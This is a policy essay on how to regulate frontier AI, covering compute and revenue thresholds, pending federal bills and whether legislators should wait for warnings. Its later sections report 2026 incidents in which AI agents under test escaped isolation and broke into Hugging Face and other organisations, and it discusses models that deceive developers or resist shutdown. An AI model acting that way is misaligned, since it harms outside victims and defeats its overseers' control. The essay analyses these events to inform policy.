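Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used to train leading models grows four- to fivefold a year. Starting from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, fivefold growth would put the largest model at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP two years later and about 9 × 10^27 by December 2026. At fourfold growth, the December 2026 figure would be about 4 × 10^27. These are extrapolations, because developers rarely publish their totals, but at either growth rate the largest models are now far above both the European and the Californian thresholds.

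Other developers later cross the same thresholds. If a company uses a tenth as much compute as the leader and both increase their compute fivefold a year, the company reaches any fixed threshold about 1.4 years (log 10 ÷ log 5) after the leader. A company with a hundredth as much reaches it about 2.9 years after. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, which GPT-4 had been the first to pass just over two years earlier.

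In October 2026, David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, criticised a draft federal bill for treating every model above 10^25 FLOP as a frontier model. He said Anthropic had written the bill. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". If the threshold never changes, the arithmetic supports his prediction, but only for companies that train large models. Many start-ups build products on somebody else's model, and whether the bill would cover them depends on how it counts the original developer's compute.

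The second trend causes the opposite mistake. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls almost threefold a year. If it falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP will take only 10^25 after log 10 ÷ log r years.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
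|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (halving every 14 months) | 3.9 years |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| 5.3-fold (halving every 5 months) | 1.4 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years |

The halving times of 14 and five months are the ends of the researchers' 95% confidence interval, so a sixfold fall is slightly faster than their data supported. The researchers measured how well models predict text, and the rate for a particular skill, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, could be quite different. Even at the slowest rate in the table, within a few years a threshold would miss many models as capable as those it was designed to cover.

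Changing the threshold can't correct both mistakes. Suppose a law sets it at 10^26 FLOP, the compute a dangerous capability requires at the time. An agency then raises the threshold fivefold a year to keep pace with the leaders, while the compute needed for the capability falls threefold a year. After two years, the threshold is 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, 225 times the 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP that the capability then requires. If the agency lowers the threshold to follow the capability, it soon covers many ordinary models.

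Legislators therefore have to decide what a threshold is for. It should rise with the frontier if they want officials to examine models whose abilities nobody has seen before, but fall if they want to stop a specific danger. The Advanced Models Act has a threshold suited to the first purpose and a preamble about the second. A developer could use well under 10^26 FLOP to make a model that helped amateurs with biological weapons, and never have to run the test. The Act's sponsors could fix this by using compute to decide who must report to the government. A separate test of weapons knowledge, which would also cover models below the threshold, could then decide who needs safeguards.

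SB 53 counts the compute a developer uses for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as initial training. That helps, because much of the recent progress came from those later stages. But the law doesn't count the compute a model uses while answering, and reasoning models do better when they use more of it.

### Counting money instead

California's $500 million revenue test avoids some of these problems. Cheaper training doesn't reduce a company's revenue, so a large developer can't drop out of the law by becoming more efficient. A small start-up doesn't come under the heavier duties just because ordinary models now use as much compute as the best ones once did. Revenue is also easier to check than compute.

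But a revenue test relies on a prediction that dangerous models will come from companies with large sales. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors might have sold almost nothing, and a laboratory that gives its models away might also have little revenue. If Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate that public models are only months behind the best ones is right, this gap could matter soon. California's law also has the gaps of a compute test, because a company must pass the 10^26 threshold before its revenue matters.

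The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. It has a narrower revenue test. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill covers a system only if training cost more than $100 million and the company offering it earned at least $500 million *from that system* in the previous year. Read literally, this test would exempt a new model at release, when its developers know least about how it will behave.

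As chips get cheaper, a cost test such as the $100 million in that bill corresponds to more compute, without anyone amending it. If the price of compute fell by 30% a year, $100 million would buy about twice as much after two years. The test is therefore somewhat better at keeping pace with the frontier, but worse at catching a known danger.

### Incidents that fall outside the definitions

SB 53 targets "catastrophic risk", which involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. One route it lists is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* described this as a worry about models going "semi-sentient".

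Singer and colleagues recount that in the year after SB 53 passed, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Legislators had been right to think that a model might do serious things its developer had not authorised. The harm so far has been far below 50 casualties or $1 billion, so these incidents support the law's account of how a catastrophe might begin but don't establish that one is likely.

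The legislators were less successful at defining what companies must report. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model could therefore break into another company's computers without triggering a report, as long as nobody was hurt and it had not deceived its developer in this way. California wanted SB 53 to supply evidence about AI's dangers, but the definition may exclude some of the most useful evidence.

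The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap, but poor forecasting can't explain it, because Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. An incident counts under the bill only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face break-in began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model. Drafters may have good reasons to exempt tests, since developers should be free to provoke bad behaviour safely, but the exemption makes sense only while the behaviour stays inside the test.

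### The federal bills in December 2026

Congress has not passed any of the main bills on frontier AI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses from January, but that President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, so the details may change.

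According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three of the bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in who would judge whether a model is dangerous. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is the exception because it specifies the danger in advance.

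| Bill | Stage | Who judges the danger | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | Independent verifiers, and the Commerce Secretary in an emergency | Emergency orders |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced in December | A regulator, helped by independent verifiers | No release without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Safety standards, and limits on the growth of capabilities |
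| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced in September | Congress, through a definition | A ban, and a pause on advanced development |

The FRONTIER Act needs the least foresight. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would require audits and incident reports but set no binding federal safety standards. The Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as quoted in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This is a conditional rule with a vague condition. It may be years before a catastrophe is clearly imminent, and by then there may be little time to stop it.

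Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a licensing law, would require developers to get approval before every release of an advanced model. Officials would therefore decide about a model that already exists rather than guess years ahead. They would still have to predict what people will do with it, and they might refuse useful models for the same reasons Dickinson thinks the Food and Drug Administration delays useful drugs.

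The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, goes furthest of the three. One of its sponsors promises in a press release that it is "built to adapt as the technology changes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues write that under the draft, CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could order developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. It could also require human oversight of AI research, in effect letting it ban research done entirely by AI.

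A limit on growth would need precise measurements. Suppose CAISI allowed a gain of 10 points a year on a scale like the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a new model appeared to gain 12. If the measurement could be off by 4 points, the true gain might be from 8 to 16, and nobody could be sure the developer had broken the rule. CAISI could instead limit training compute, which is easier to measure, but developers would then have an even stronger reason to look for methods that need less of it.

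Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, the leading score on Epoch AI's index would rise by 21 points in that time, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The delay gives officials time to write standards, but those standards would have to cover models that don't exist when the writing starts.

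### Banning a system that doesn't exist

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit a kind of AI that nobody has built. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency sets safety requirements. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that executives who broke the law could go to prison for decades, and that Sanders plans to revive the bill in January.

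According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without permission and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. Current models already do some of this. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI, and models have broken into outside systems.

The effect of such a list depends heavily on how its criteria combine. If meeting any one of them were enough to classify a model as superintelligent, the ban could apply to products people use today. If a model had to meet all of them, a developer could build something extremely dangerous that stayed legal because it shut down on request. Experience with SB 53 also suggests that any list legislators choose will probably leave out something important.

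Under the bill, officials would also have to make forecasts. TechRadar points out that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities add up to something unacceptable. For a ban to work, they would have to decide this before the developer finished training, since a superintelligent system might be dangerous before its release. The preamble of the Advanced Models Act is modest by comparison, because scientists can already test whether a model helps people with biology.

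### Leaving the forecast to someone else

Legislators can avoid writing a doubtful prediction into a statute by asking an agency to make it later. Schuett and colleagues recommend a version of this, starting with broad principles, such as a duty to develop frontier models safely, and adding detailed rules as regulators learn more. Like the standards Dickinson prefers, principles leave someone to judge later whether a company has met them. Schuett and colleagues think regulators with limited expertise would be better at making that judgment than at writing detailed rules. This is plausible, but the law's effectiveness would then depend on how capable the regulator's staff are.

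A strict law can be weak if the agency carrying it out lacks resources. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found this problem in a proposed framework that would make CAISI evaluate every frontier model before its release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would matter only if CAISI had enough people and equipment to keep up. The institute also cites a 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Congress left the definition of those incidents for later, and four years after the law passed, officials still had not settled which incidents count.

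Supporters of the FRONTIER Act want independent verifiers to do much of the checking of AI models. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that nobody can write perfect rules and leave them unchanged. He prefers a competitive market of verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Competition could make verifiers quicker to adopt new tests, but it could also reward lenient ones, as it did among credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Accountability for outcomes is also weak when disasters are rare, because a careless verifier might approve unsafe models for years before anything went wrong, just as a poor forecaster of catastrophes can go undetected.

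An agency also answers to a president. The Commerce Secretary could have the power to stop a dangerous model and never use it, because the president thought doing so would cost too much or help China. A different president could use the same power against a company for political reasons. Courts may narrow what an agency can do, since the Supreme Court told judges in 2024 to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Broad wording that lets a regulator adapt to new technology also gives companies more to argue about in court.

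State laws could make up for some of a federal regulator's mistakes. The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew, would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That would have relied on federal officials having covered every important danger for that long. The FRONTIER Act's revised outline and the other two Commerce Department bills would let states keep stronger rules. A state could then act on a danger the federal regulator had missed, but it could not free developers from a federal rule that turned out to be useless.

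## Whether waiting would bring warning in time to legislate

Legislators got some details of these laws wrong because they had to guess what the first serious incidents would look like. Waiting for those incidents would have left them less to guess, but waiting works only if a warning comes before the catastrophe and leaves enough time to pass a law.

### Dean Ball's case for waiting

The policy analyst Dean Ball argued for waiting in 2024, while California was debating SB 1047. In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, he called the bill premature. He expected evidence of danger to appear before a catastrophe, and thought legislators could then write a law to fit the danger. He also expected that the same evidence would probably prompt action by the federal government, which he considered better suited to the job than California.

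Ball thought that people who feared waiting had to believe three things at once:

1. Models will leap from being able to do little harm to being able to do catastrophic harm.
2. Nobody will control those models, because developers publish them or guard them badly, or because a hostile group builds its own.
3. Governments will stay indifferent while this happens, over perhaps 6 to 18 months.

He found the first belief the most plausible. The damage from a cyberattack depends more on the target's value than on the attacker's skill, so even a barely capable model might find a valuable, poorly defended target. He doubted the second because companies such as OpenAI can watch how customers use their models and cut off anyone who misuses them. He answered the third by recalling that the federal government took control of much of daily life within weeks during the covid pandemic. It could also use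 emergency powers to seize AI companies' chips and models.

Ball's opponents can make their case with a weaker version of the third belief. A government can take a danger seriously and still fail to pass a law, because its members disagree about what the law should do. The pandemic is also an awkward example, since the government moved quickly only once the virus was spreading.

In 2025, after five months in the White House, Ball said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that democratic governments should mostly react to events. His main worry was that an early rule would commit society to the wrong path. For example, developers want models that can learn new skills on the job. They might do this by giving a model a very large working memory, in which case the rules would need little change. Or the model might rewrite its own parameters as it learned, which would create quite different risks. Ball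 did not want a law that assumed either approach.

Ball made exceptions for well-defined threats. Mathematicians have very good reason to believe that quantum computers could break today's encryption, so the US government has set standards for replacements in advance. He also included stronger defences against biological and cyber attacks, though he thought those problems were less neatly defined.

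By then he also supported SB 53. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, about a month after the last amendments to SB 1047, and Ball saw how quickly such models were likely to improve. He changed his mind when the evidence changed, as he recommends. But SB 53 did not take effect until January 2026, about 16 months after o1-preview came out. That is near the end of Ball's 6-to-18-month window, even though the law was mild and caused little controversy.

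Ball joined OpenAI in 2026 to lead a team working on its policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). In an October lecture at Harvard, he predicted that AI-related cyber incidents would get worse and that much of frontier AI governance would be "built in a state of crisis", according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). If he is right, his earlier argument is weaker, because legislators in a crisis have little time to fit a law to the danger.

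### The option value of waiting

The option value of waiting is what people gain by postponing a decision that is hard to reverse until they know more. In The Dispatch's *Is AI Moving Too Fast or Is Regulation?*, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute applies the idea to AI laws. He borrows it from finance, where a real option is a company's right, but not its obligation, to make an investment. For instance, a mining company that owns a deposit can open the mine now, or leave the ore in the ground and decide later, when it has seen where the price is going.

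Rinehart thinks regulators face the same choice, so a law's immediate benefits must exceed its costs by enough to make up for the lost chance to write it later with better information.

His main examples were bills in Texas and Virginia about matters such as discrimination by AI systems. Waiting is fairly safe there, because existing law already covers much of the harm and courts can compensate victims. Neither is true of a pandemic. A legislature can also wait too long to act, because no later law can recall a model once its developer has published it.

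The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made an early version of the argument in 1974, about whether to develop natural areas. They showed that when development cannot be undone and knowledge is improving, people should be more reluctant to develop than a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits suggests, even if they are not averse to risk.

In their case, the project was the irreversible step, so option value favoured holding it back. The same reasoning could favour delaying the publication of a powerful AI model. Rinehart uses it to argue for delaying the law. Both uses are legitimate, because a rule is also hard to undo once companies and officials have organised around it.

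### A two-period example

Suppose a legislature can pass a law now or wait for a second period, when it will know whether the danger is real. Its choice depends on four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the danger is real.
- *K* is the cost of regulating early for nothing.
- *D* is the loss that an early law would avert if the danger is real.
- *q* is the chance that a real danger does its harm before the legislature has had a warning and passed a law.

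If the legislature acts now, it wastes K whenever the danger turns out not to be real, for an average cost of (1 − p)K. If it waits, it loses D whenever the danger is real and the harm arrives first, for an average cost of pqD. Waiting is better if

(1 − p)K > pqD.

With p at 5%, K at 1 and D at 100, acting early wastes 0.95 on average, and waiting loses 5q. The two are equal when q, the chance that the harm would come first, is 0.19, so the legislature should wait if it thinks q is lower than that.

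The answer changes a great deal with p.

| Chance that the danger is real (p) | Break-even q |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 |
| 5% | 0.19 |
| 20% | 0.04 |

If the harm has a 1% chance of happening, waiting is better unless the harm is almost certain to come before any warning, but if the chance is 20%, even a small chance of being too late justifies an early law. Legislators who expect the same amount of warning can therefore disagree about waiting because they disagree about how likely the harm is.

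Irreversibility affects both K and D. Suppose an unnecessary law costs 0.2 a year. If the legislature repeals it after two years, K is 0.4 and the break-even q is about 0.08. If it survives for 20 years, K is 4 and the break-even q is 0.76. So if the critics are right that bad laws persist, that is a strong argument for waiting. A sunset clause that worked would be a strong argument for acting early. An irreparable loss makes D larger. If D were 1,000 and K were 1, the break-even q would be about 0.02.

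The example assumes, among other simplifications, that a later law would work only as well as an early one, whereas Ball expects it to work better. If a later law would avert 20 more units of loss than an early one, the break-even q rises from 0.19 to about 0.33. The increase holds only if the legislature could not have improved the early law in the meantime.

The example also includes only two choices. A legislature could instead spend a little to reduce q by first requiring developers to test their models and report incidents. The formula also doesn't provide a value for p.

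Waiting can fail because the harm comes without a useful warning, or because the law comes too late even after a warning. If the chance of a useful warning is 90% and the chance of a law in time after that is also 90%, waiting succeeds 81% of the time. The chance that it fails, q, is then 0.19, which is exactly the break-even point. If the chance of a law in time is only 50%, q rises to 0.55. Events in 2026 provide some evidence about both chances.

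### The incidents of 2026

The first warning, which was about a capability, came in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could quickly find flaws in widely used software. Anthropic shared it with only about 50 technology firms so that they could fix the flaws. Edesess (2026), in *We don't know enough yet about AI to regulate it*, took this as a reason to keep waiting. He argued that nobody could have written a suitable rule beforehand and that the developer had acted sensibly without one. He proposed that an industry consortium set standards first.

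Edesess concedes that a danger like this may leave little time for regulation to take effect, which is an argument against starting late. The good outcome also depended on Anthropic's choice. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Hashim quotes the policy commentator Dave Kasten, who pointed out that Anthropic had released Mythos internally about a month before the US government knew of it.

The next warnings came from AI agents acting without authorisation. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off during the test. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had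 joined the attack.

Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests. The test environment had stayed connected to the internet after a misunderstanding with a testing partner. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites.

| Incident | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
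| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents probe government websites | Summer | By 25 September |

The dates of the Hugging Face attack come from OpenAI's technical report. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the Anthropic tests began in April, so the public heard about the first ones at least three months later. AP reported in September that OpenAI's agents had probed the government sites during the summer.

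### How quickly governments and companies responded

The executive branch moved fast after the Mythos announcement. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes a remarkable shift among officials who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. In June, President Trump signed an order asking developers to submit their most advanced models for voluntary review, up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. The same month, the government imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use, then lifted the controls. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, call this an unprecedented expansion of federal oversight.

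Ball was therefore right that the government could act abruptly once it felt threatened, but its action did not fit the danger well. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the export controls, and a technology company sued. Before June, Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* had already reported that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no set thresholds for doing so. Ball called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

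Companies also responded, with OpenAI pausing training of its most capable models in September and Anthropic postponing its next training run in November. On 29 September, Trump, who had dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax" earlier that month, signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. AP describes the accord as relying largely on measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors.

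Some states went further. Illinois's requirement for yearly audits was the first of its kind, according to Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*. Florida tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

Members of Congress introduced bills within days of OpenAI's disclosure, but progress then slowed. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills from a bipartisan AI package cleared a House committee in July, and that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The main safety bill was before a different committee and had not had a hearing. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the process "frustratingly slow".

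The House also had only one more week in session before a break that lasted until after the midterm elections, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quoted House Speaker Mike Johnson as saying that AI companies could police themselves.

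Congress had passed no binding law on frontier model safety by 4 December, eight months after the Mythos announcement and 20 weeks after Hugging Face reported the break-in. AP found no clear consensus on what such a law should contain.

Ball's window is still open, and if it opened with Mythos, it runs until October 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in the new Congress. But if Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, an override would require 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even with every Democrat's vote, the bill's supporters could need 31 more in the House and 11 more in the Senate.

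### Two readings of the record

The events of 2026 give some support to people who favour waiting. The warnings came before any catastrophe, and they gave legislators particular failures to study in place of a vague worry about models escaping control. In July, the White House announced a clearinghouse to coordinate work on software flaws discovered by AI, which is the kind of targeted response Ball had hoped for.

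But the warnings reached the public partly because companies chose to disclose them. The think tank IAPS concludes in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably fell below the reporting thresholds in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later (Arnold and Llerena 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). If OpenAI had kept quiet, legislators would have known that an autonomous agent had attacked a company, but perhaps not that the agent came from a leading developer's own test.

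Late disclosure doesn't prove that a company hid anything. According to its report, OpenAI discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. It told the public the next day. The reason for a delay hardly affects q, though, because legislators can't respond to an incident they haven't heard about.

Several incidents also happened during testing, and at least one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. A law that applied only from release would not have covered these tests. In a debate with Max Tegmark, a critic of AI development, hosted by Liron Shapira, Ball doubted that any leading company would release a model that seemed likely to pose a risk on the scale of overthrowing the government. He may well be right, but keeping a model unreleased didn't protect Hugging Face. His 2024 essay considered whether developers might control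 their models badly, but dealt mainly with misuse by customers.

Laws written after a warning do not always fit the danger either. As drafted, the AI Kill Switch Act might not even cover the Hugging Face break-in. Its sponsors may correct this, but the bill is evidence that seeing an incident is not enough to make legislators write rules that fit.

A warning must also persuade the people who can block a law. Some security experts had expected policymakers to act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). Three Mile Island is the American nuclear plant where a 1979 accident led to stricter safety rules. The Hugging Face attack convinced many members of Congress, but not enough to pass a law by December. A worse incident would probably convince more people, but it would do so by causing more of the harm the law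 was supposed to prevent.

For cyberattacks, the events of 2026 suggest that a warning is likely but a timely federal law is much less likely. If a legislator puts the first at 95% and the second at 50%, q is about 0.53, far above the break-even value of 0.19. The chance of a timely law would have to be about 85% for waiting to break even. Someone who thinks executive orders and company pauses can substitute for a law might accept a figure that high. The record covers less than a year in one country, so none of these numbers deserves much confidence.

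### Harms that may come without smaller ones first

Computer break-ins give frequent warnings because most do limited damage. Suppose one harmful incident in a thousand is catastrophic. The chance that at least ten smaller ones come first is then 0.999¹⁰, or about 99%. In October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson, a hacker used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites, and each breach gave defenders some information.

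An engineered pandemic might not work like that. Few people would attempt one, failed attempts might stay secret, and a pathogen that spreads easily between people doesn't stop after a small outbreak. If half of all successful releases would become pandemics, the first has a 50% chance of being a catastrophe. Unless some other kind of warning came first, q would be at least 0.5 even if the legislature could pass a law overnight.

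Ball accepted in Hyperdimensional that a model able to help make a biological weapon could presumably help make a potent one, such as a nastier form of the covid virus. He thought people somewhat overrated the risk, because an attacker would still need equipment and have to carry out many steps in the real world. That is a reason to assign the danger a lower probability, but it doesn't make a warning any more likely if the danger is real.

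Warnings about the misuse of biology could come from other sources, such as a suspicious order for DNA, a failed plot or a trial in which a model helps untrained people with laboratory work. Someone has to be looking for these warnings to notice them, and legislators would have to act on them before there were any victims. Mythos gives some reason for hope, because the administration changed its position after learning what the model could do and before any disaster. But a trial of biological skills is harder to interpret than a list of software flaws, and Congress has not yet passed a law even after real break-ins.

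The case for waiting is therefore weaker for a pandemic than for cyberattacks, unless the danger is very unlikely to be real. Even if p is 1%, the break-even q is about 0.1 when the loss is 1,000 units and the early cost is 1 unit. The weapons test in the Advanced Models Act would cost less than a full licensing system, and it could provide a warning before the first attack. A legislature that wants to wait for evidence about biological weapons has good reason to require that test first.
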